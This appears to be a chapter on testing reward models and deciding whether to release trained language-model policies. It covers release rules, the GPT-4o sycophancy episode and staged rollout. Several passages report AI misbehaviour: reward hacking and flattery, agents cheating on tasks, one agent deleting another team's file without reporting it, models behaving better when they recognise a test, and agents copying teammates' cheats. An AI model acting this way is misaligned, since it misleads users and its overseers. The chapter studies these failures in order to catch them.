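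A sharp rise in disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a good reason to send that version of the policy to raters. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the ensemble's average score with accurate labels, disagreement nearly tripled during training. Low disagreement doesn't show that the answers are good, because all the models may make the same mistake. It is even weaker evidence if training penalised disagreement, since the policy has then learned to avoid answers on which the models disagree. Tracking simple features such as lists and length in each saved version's answers takes almost no effort, and would have caught the jump from 8% to 50%.

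### Why labels need refreshing

If a trial shows that quality peaks too early, the developer can collect human labels on the trained policy's own answers and retrain the reward model. The trial has already produced some of these labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained their next reward model on data that included more than 8,000 added comparisons between summaries from two of their trained policies.

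Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on answers from successive stages of the project. Its accuracy was 74% on the earliest answers, 70% on answers chosen by best-of-n and 67% on answers from policies trained with human feedback. Some of that drop is probably because people agreed with each other less about the later answers, which lowers the highest accuracy a reward model could reach.

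A controlled experiment tested whether the freshness of the labels mattered or only their number. One policy learned from about 44,000 early comparisons, and another, with identical training settings, learned from the same number split evenly among the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so spending part of a fixed labelling budget on newer answers gave better results.

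Meta repeatedly checked its training runs for *Llama 2* with fresh human judgements. It collected preferences in weekly batches, eventually over a million comparisons, and trained five successive versions of the policy. Before each new round of training, raters compared answers from the latest policies, because the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta kept 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. After training a new policy, it included answers from both that policy and the previous one in the next round of labelling, so it could compare the two without extra labelling.

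Another round of training can also make a policy worse at some tasks. The third version of the Llama policy was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier ones, which the team discovered by reading its answers. Meta had trained that version only on answers from the one before it. According to the report, including the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. A developer should therefore compare each new policy with several older ones, not just the last.

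*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied four rounds of refreshing the reward model, using small models and a stand-in reward in place of human judgements. Overoptimisation shrank each round but never disappeared, and most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy each time was the safest choice, because policies continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

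### Updating the reward model during training

Several newer methods update the reward model while the policy is still training. The most important difference between them is where the new information comes from.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collected new preferences after every 64 prompts and updated both models each time. Their method also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary training with 200,000. Earlier methods of this type improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer.

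A reward model based on Gemini both supplied the labels in that experiment and judged the results. The tenfold saving is therefore good evidence that the method learns a fixed set of preferences efficiently. It doesn't show that people would like the answers more, because a policy that exploited the reward model's faults would also have scored well.

Other methods need no new human labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to a sample of the policy's latest answers after each pass of PPO, which made the policy improve faster. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and updates a small part of the reward model at every step. This raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat test, by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary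 training.

Their training pairs are the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If the reward model gives the top score to a letter that threatens to take the sister to court, the update treats that letter as the preferred answer. The method can help a reward model follow changes in the policy, but it adds no new information about what people want.

Outcomes can supply that information when a program can check them, as it can for code but not for a letter to a relative. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model and a policy together on computer tasks, text games and coding, partly by rewarding judgements that fitted the final result. In the text games, the reward model's accuracy in judging single steps rose from 47.0% to 52.4%, and to 56.4% when the system also adjusted task difficulty.

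A developer can also update the reward model only when something goes wrong. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports that testing the reward models beforehand often failed to prevent a bias towards long answers during training. The developers therefore monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model as soon as the policy began to exploit the bias.

All these methods make validation harder in one respect, because the reward model changes during training and the final version is not the one that passed the earlier tests. So the trial has to test the whole update procedure. It helps to save a copy of the reward model with each version of the policy and test each copy on the same held-out human judgements, to see whether an update has made it fail on cases it used to get right.

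### What a short trial can miss

A trial supports using the reward model only up to the strongest optimisation it tested. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers deliberately gave a judge model a bias, such as higher scores for answers that praise themselves, and trained policies on its scores. A second judge without the bias measured the real quality. Policies began to exploit the self-praise bias only after a certain point in training, so a trial that ended earlier would have missed this. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the policy never exploited the bias. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was rare in those datasets and that longer training might have uncovered it.

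A small sample can easily miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dreadful, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of including none, and it takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. As with a held-out test, the developer can add prompts on rare but serious subjects, but only on subjects someone has thought of.

Fresh judgements from the same kind of rater also repeat the same errors, so a model that has become more flattering can appear to have improved. Some comparisons should therefore go to experts or better-informed raters.

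Most trials also end when the rater has read the answer. *Llama 2* evaluated only the last reply in each conversation and suggested rating the whole experience over several turns instead. Even that would take only minutes, while the man didn't regret the letter to his sister until spring. To detect effects like this, a developer has to follow real users for weeks or months, which is usually possible only after giving some of them the new policy.

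## Deciding whether to release

Some faults appear only after people have used a policy for months, so a developer has to decide at some point that the evidence is good enough without having seen every fault. No single passing mark, such as 80% accuracy on held-out judgements, works for every use.

### Why there is no passing mark

A reward model can be good enough for one use and dangerous in another. Suppose one is 70% accurate and its only errors are independent noise. The draft it scores highest out of four will be, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations better than a random draft, which is a useful gain for very little computing. If the reward model also gives its top score to one bad answer in 1,000, as in the earlier example, best-of-4 would rarely return that answer, but training with a weak KL penalty could make the policy produce it most of the time.

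When a reward model is used to grade other models, its random errors average out over many prompts. Suppose policy A's answer is better than policy B's on 55% of prompts. A reward model that is right 70% of the time and errs at random will score A higher on 52% of prompts, and about 2,400 prompts are enough to detect that lead. But if the reward model favors B's model family, adding prompts may only increase confidence in the wrong winner.

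How good a reward model must be also depends on how much harm its mistakes could do. The standard should be higher if a mistake could lead to a wrong dose of medicine than if it could only lead to a dull limerick. A bad training run that the developer throws away wastes only money and time.

The decision also depends on what the new reward model would replace. If the current model scores 66% on a set of test pairs, a new one that scores 70% on the same pairs is probably worth trying, even if both scores look low. If the current model scores 75%, it isn't. And if raters disagree so much that the highest achievable score is 72%, a model that scores 70% has little room for improvement.

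### Four release rules

For a trained policy, the natural alternative is the system that people already use. Suppose a new policy wins 51% of 2,500 comparisons with the current one, gives one dangerous answer to 300 prompts about medicines, and leaves two of five expert testers uneasy. Four common kinds of rule treat it differently:

| Rule | Result for this policy |
|---|---|
| Better than the current system | Fails, because the 95% interval runs from 49% to 53% |
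| No worse than the current system by more than two points | Passes, because the interval stays above 48% |
| No failure in any critical category | Fails |
| Expert approval | Depends on whether all five must agree |

Requiring an improvement makes sense if better answers are the only reason for the update. If the new policy is cheaper or fixes a security fault, users gain even if the answers are only as good as before. A margin for how much worse the answers may be suits that case better.

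Both of those rules use an average, which can hide a severe failure in a critical category, so there is a case for a separate rule on such categories. If prompts about medicines make up 2% of the total, a policy could lose every comparison on them, win 51% of the rest and still come out level overall.

Even a policy that passes a "no failure" rule may fail too often. If none of $n$ answers fails, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 300 answers, that limit is about 1%, which would still be terrible for questions about overdoses. The rule also gets harder to pass as testing gets more thorough. With 20 categories and 300 prompts in each, a policy that fails once in 1,000 answers has only a 0.25% chance of passing. A developer under pressure to launch might then test less, or quietly change what counts as a failure. It is better to set an allowed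 failure rate for each category before testing.

Experts can catch faults that nobody has written a test for, but whether they approve the model depends heavily on who the developer asks and what they happen to try.

A sensible policy would combine these rules by requiring a margin for overall quality, setting firm limits for the critical categories and letting experts at least delay a launch.

### Working out a margin

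Let $\hat w$ be the new policy's win rate over $N$ independent comparisons, and $m$ the largest loss the developer will accept. The policy passes if the bottom of the 95% interval stays above the limit:

$$\hat w - 1.96\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt N} \;>\; 0.5 - m$$

With 2,500 comparisons, the standard error is one percentage point, so an even result has a 95% confidence interval from 48.04% to 51.96%. This only just excludes a loss of more than two points.

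This is a lot of labelling for a modest conclusion. Even with 2,500 comparisons, the new policy has only about a 52% chance of passing if the two policies are equally good. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 4,900 comparisons. Ties reduce the number needed a little. If raters call 30% of comparisons a tie and each tie counts as half a win, about 1,700 comparisons give the same precision as 2,400 with no ties.

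Finding no significant difference in a small test doesn't show that the new policy is no worse. With 400 comparisons, a policy whose true win rate is 46% would show no significant difference nearly two-thirds of the time. This standard becomes easier to meet as the test gets smaller, whereas the margin rule becomes harder to meet.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose each of five updates wins 48% of comparisons with the version before it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fifth update would win 40% of comparisons with the original, although every release stayed within the margin. The developer should therefore keep an old version as a fixed point of comparison.

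The margin is how much quality the developer will give up for the update's other benefits. No calculation can determine it, and someone has to choose it before seeing the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had plenty of measurements when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published a week later, is an unusually frank account of how a company decides whether to release a model.

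OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each combined many small changes that the company had first tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI already trained its models on several weighted reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

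Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a model learns from ratings of single answers rather than comparisons between pairs. If it predicts a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(r(x,y))$, a score of zero always means a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, whereas comparisons can't provide a fixed zero. But the scores reflect the tastes of the users who choose to rate answers, and Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

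Before launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check. Offline tests covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Internal experts spent time talking to the model. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, an A/B test gave some users the new version and compared their responses with those of people using the old one, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

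Before OpenAI launched a new version of GPT-4o, the offline results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process had no sycophancy test. OpenAI had to choose between acting on the good results and acting on the testers' doubts, and it decided to launch the model.

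The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported replies that praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

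OpenAI's tentative explanation is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Simple arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless alone can do this. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.3 more than a flattering one, the starting policy produces both equally often, and the KL penalty has strength $\beta = 0.1$. The trained policy then produces the candid reply about 20 times as often. Suppose also that each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.12 relative to the candid one. With any one change, the policy still produces the candid reply about six times as often, but with all three, it produces the flattering reply about 1.8 times as often.

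### Which check could have caught it

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have caught the flattery. OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it, along with other signals, so both steps could favor the same flattering answers. A user who liked being flattered would have clicked thumbs-up within a minute, and ten thousand more users like that would only have narrowed the confidence interval.

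OpenAI could first have tested the new thumbs signal before training, by using it to score controlled pairs of candid and flattering replies. This would have shown which kind of reply the signal favored, but not its effect in combination with the other changes. To measure that effect, OpenAI needed to score the same pairs with the full weighted reward and compare the finished model with one trained without the thumbs signal.

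Testing the finished model for sycophancy would have been the most direct check. Georgetown Law lists two public datasets for this, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included an instruction against sycophancy. The choice of prompts would have mattered, because many sycophancy tests check whether a model agrees with a false statement. A model could pass those and still encourage someone who wants to quit a job in a rage.

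Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the overoptimisation experiments, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. If so, OpenAI could also have checked for it before the launch by showing other people a sample of conversations from consenting users, then reading the ones that users liked but the other people found alarming.

### When testers feel uneasy

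OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers. This applies to other releases too, because measurements cover only the faults that somebody thought to measure, while a person talking to the model for an afternoon can notice faults nobody anticipated. Lambert adds that AI researchers are trained to improve scores, so they tend to underrate anything that isn't quantified.

Hindsight may make the testers look more reliable than they are. They objected before a launch that went wrong, but OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Lambert says that models with odd behaviour are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is off. These testers hadn't identified the problem either. A rule that lets any vague discomfort stop a launch could also stop good updates, including ones that some people find colder because the model is less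 flattering.

Much of this disagreement disappears if unease leads to a delay instead of a veto. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault that the measurements miss, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those updates and 20% of the others. Unease then raises the chance of a hidden fault from 5% to 14%, so about six in seven vetoes would block an update without one. Spending a week looking for the cause would still be worthwhile if the search usually found any hidden fault and a bad release did much more than seven times as much harm as the delay. The testers would have to say which conversations bothered them, and the developer could turn those into a test.

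OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Previously, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or people's impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates with volunteers first in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

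### What developers disclose

OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights of its reward signals, the size of the A/B test or the scores the update had to reach. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had approved the release, what the performance threshold was and what testing showed that the fixes worked. It noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of the fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them. OpenAI's 2026 investigation of its models' goblin habit is more specific about a single reward signal, but the company traced the habit only after models with it had reached users.

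Anthropic's 2026 documents give more detail about what happens during training. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the tests it ran on the model, has sections on monitoring behaviour during training and on testing for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without really doing it. A summary called *Reward Hacking* reports that on coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, the model cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when told not to. Earlier models had cheated more.

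Digital Applied (2026) picked out a figure from the training runs in the next system card, from June. In coding environments where cheating was a particular risk, about 24% of episodes showed hidden signs that the model was aware of being graded. This figure is closer to a check on the reward than any test of the finished model is, because it measures behaviour while the reward is shaping it.

The June card also shows that a known regression needn't stop a launch. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. It mostly addressed this by changing the standing instructions in its claude.ai app, and left changes to training for future models. Changing the instructions is quick, and OpenAI did the same on the Sunday after its launch. But instructions in one app don't protect people who use the model through another company's product.

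Anthropic described the June model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, a comparison in the spirit of the margin rule. By September the company had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It still released the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it only "somewhat unlikely" that the training processes produced widespread, undetected misalignment. These judgements concern catastrophe, so they are weak evidence about whether a reward model prefers flattering advice.

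Open-model developers have sometimes disclosed more about their reward models. The Llama 2 and MiniMax-M1 reports, for example, describe how the developers tested and updated theirs. These details help outsiders judge a method, but they don't show what result would have stopped the release.

### How often released models cheat

Outside tests can partly make up for what developers leave out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat as agents carrying out ordinary tasks. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

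| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
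| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large, with an interval for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but it can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. Cheating also varies between models from the same company, and two of Google's differ by more than 50 points.

If an automatic check accepts a shortcut, training will make the shortcut more common, so a high cheating rate is a reason to suspect that the training rewards encouraged cheating or failed to penalise it. The tracker can't confirm this because it tests the finished model, whose behaviour may also reflect other training or instructions. Most of this cheating also occurs on tasks with definite answers to check, so it is weak evidence about reward models for helpfulness, except as a warning that policies find loopholes even where an answer key exists. Gray Swan's sycophancy test,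 on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%, is more relevant to helpfulness.

Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. An earlier audit of similar tasks by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of all logs. Strict warnings cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of them cheat more. Automated monitors also miss cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, treats its cheating figures as lower bounds, and NIST warns that its figures describe what its tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model.

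A low cheating rate may mean that the model recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can tell how much to discount a good result.

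Testing agents one at a time can also miss cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The share that cheated was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A developer whose product runs agents in teams therefore has to test them in teams before release.

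### What to write down

A release decision is easier to check and reverse if the developer has recorded the reasons for it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. The questions fall under five headings: the context, the criteria, how the user developed the judge, the final set-up, and how well the judge works.

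Several questions about judges apply directly to reward models. Whose values do the criteria embed, and what do the criteria miss? Did the test set include hard cases? What harm could a wrong result do? What is the plan for maintaining or retiring a judge that stays in use? This last question is easy to forget once a reward model has passed its tests. Chehbouni and colleagues also object to the habit of validating a judge only by its correlation with a reference score, because a valid evaluation should consider the consequences of using the scores.

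The record for a reward model should also state the policy, method and maximum KL divergence the developer approved it for, since a trial supports nothing beyond those conditions. If there are several reward signals, it should give their weights. It should also name the person who can stop the release, which would have answered one of Georgetown Law's questions about GPT-4o. Adding a new signal or changing the base model should cancel the approval until someone repeats the tests.

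Answering forty-five questions can also become a formality. OpenAI could have answered every one honestly in April 2025 and still launched, unless one of the answers had been grounds for blocking the launch.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A staged release gives the new policy to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. In 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week and a fault caused serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, a full release would produce 50,000 cases a week, and a release to 1% of users would produce 500. About 30,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, so even a small stage can reveal faults that no affordable trial would find.

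Somebody still has to recognise the case, and in April 2025 the early users mostly liked what they saw. Volunteers in an alpha phase are also likely to be more experienced than typical users, and perhaps less likely to ask a chatbot about a quarrel. If the volunteers received personal advice, the developer could ask some of them again after a month whether they were glad they had followed it.

Public complaints can also help a developer decide what to test next. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public reports of AI agents misbehaving. Of its 3,607 incidents, a language model labelled 328 as sycophancy and 217 as reward hacking. The reports come from places such as GitHub and Hacker News and are unverified. Nobody knows how many conversations went well, so the counts can't be used to calculate how often these failures occur.

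To decide whether to roll back a release, the developer needs to measure how often a problem occurs. Suppose it checks a random 1,000 conversations a day and knows that 5% of the old version's replies were sycophantic. If it raised an alarm whenever a day's rate was above the old one at the 5% significance level, a new version that was no worse would have about a 79% chance of triggering a false alarm within 30 days. Raising the alarm only at 73 or more sycophantic replies in a day reduces that chance to about 3%. This threshold would almost certainly catch a jump to 10% on the first day, but it would take nearly three weeks on average to catch a rise to 6%, so the developer should also add up the results over longer periods.

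The developer should set these limits before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. It must also keep the old version ready to run. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it still had it, but the rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on the newer model's advice. A developer that publishes open weights can't roll back a release. It can publish a better model later but can't make people who downloaded the first one switch, so it needs stronger evidence before release.
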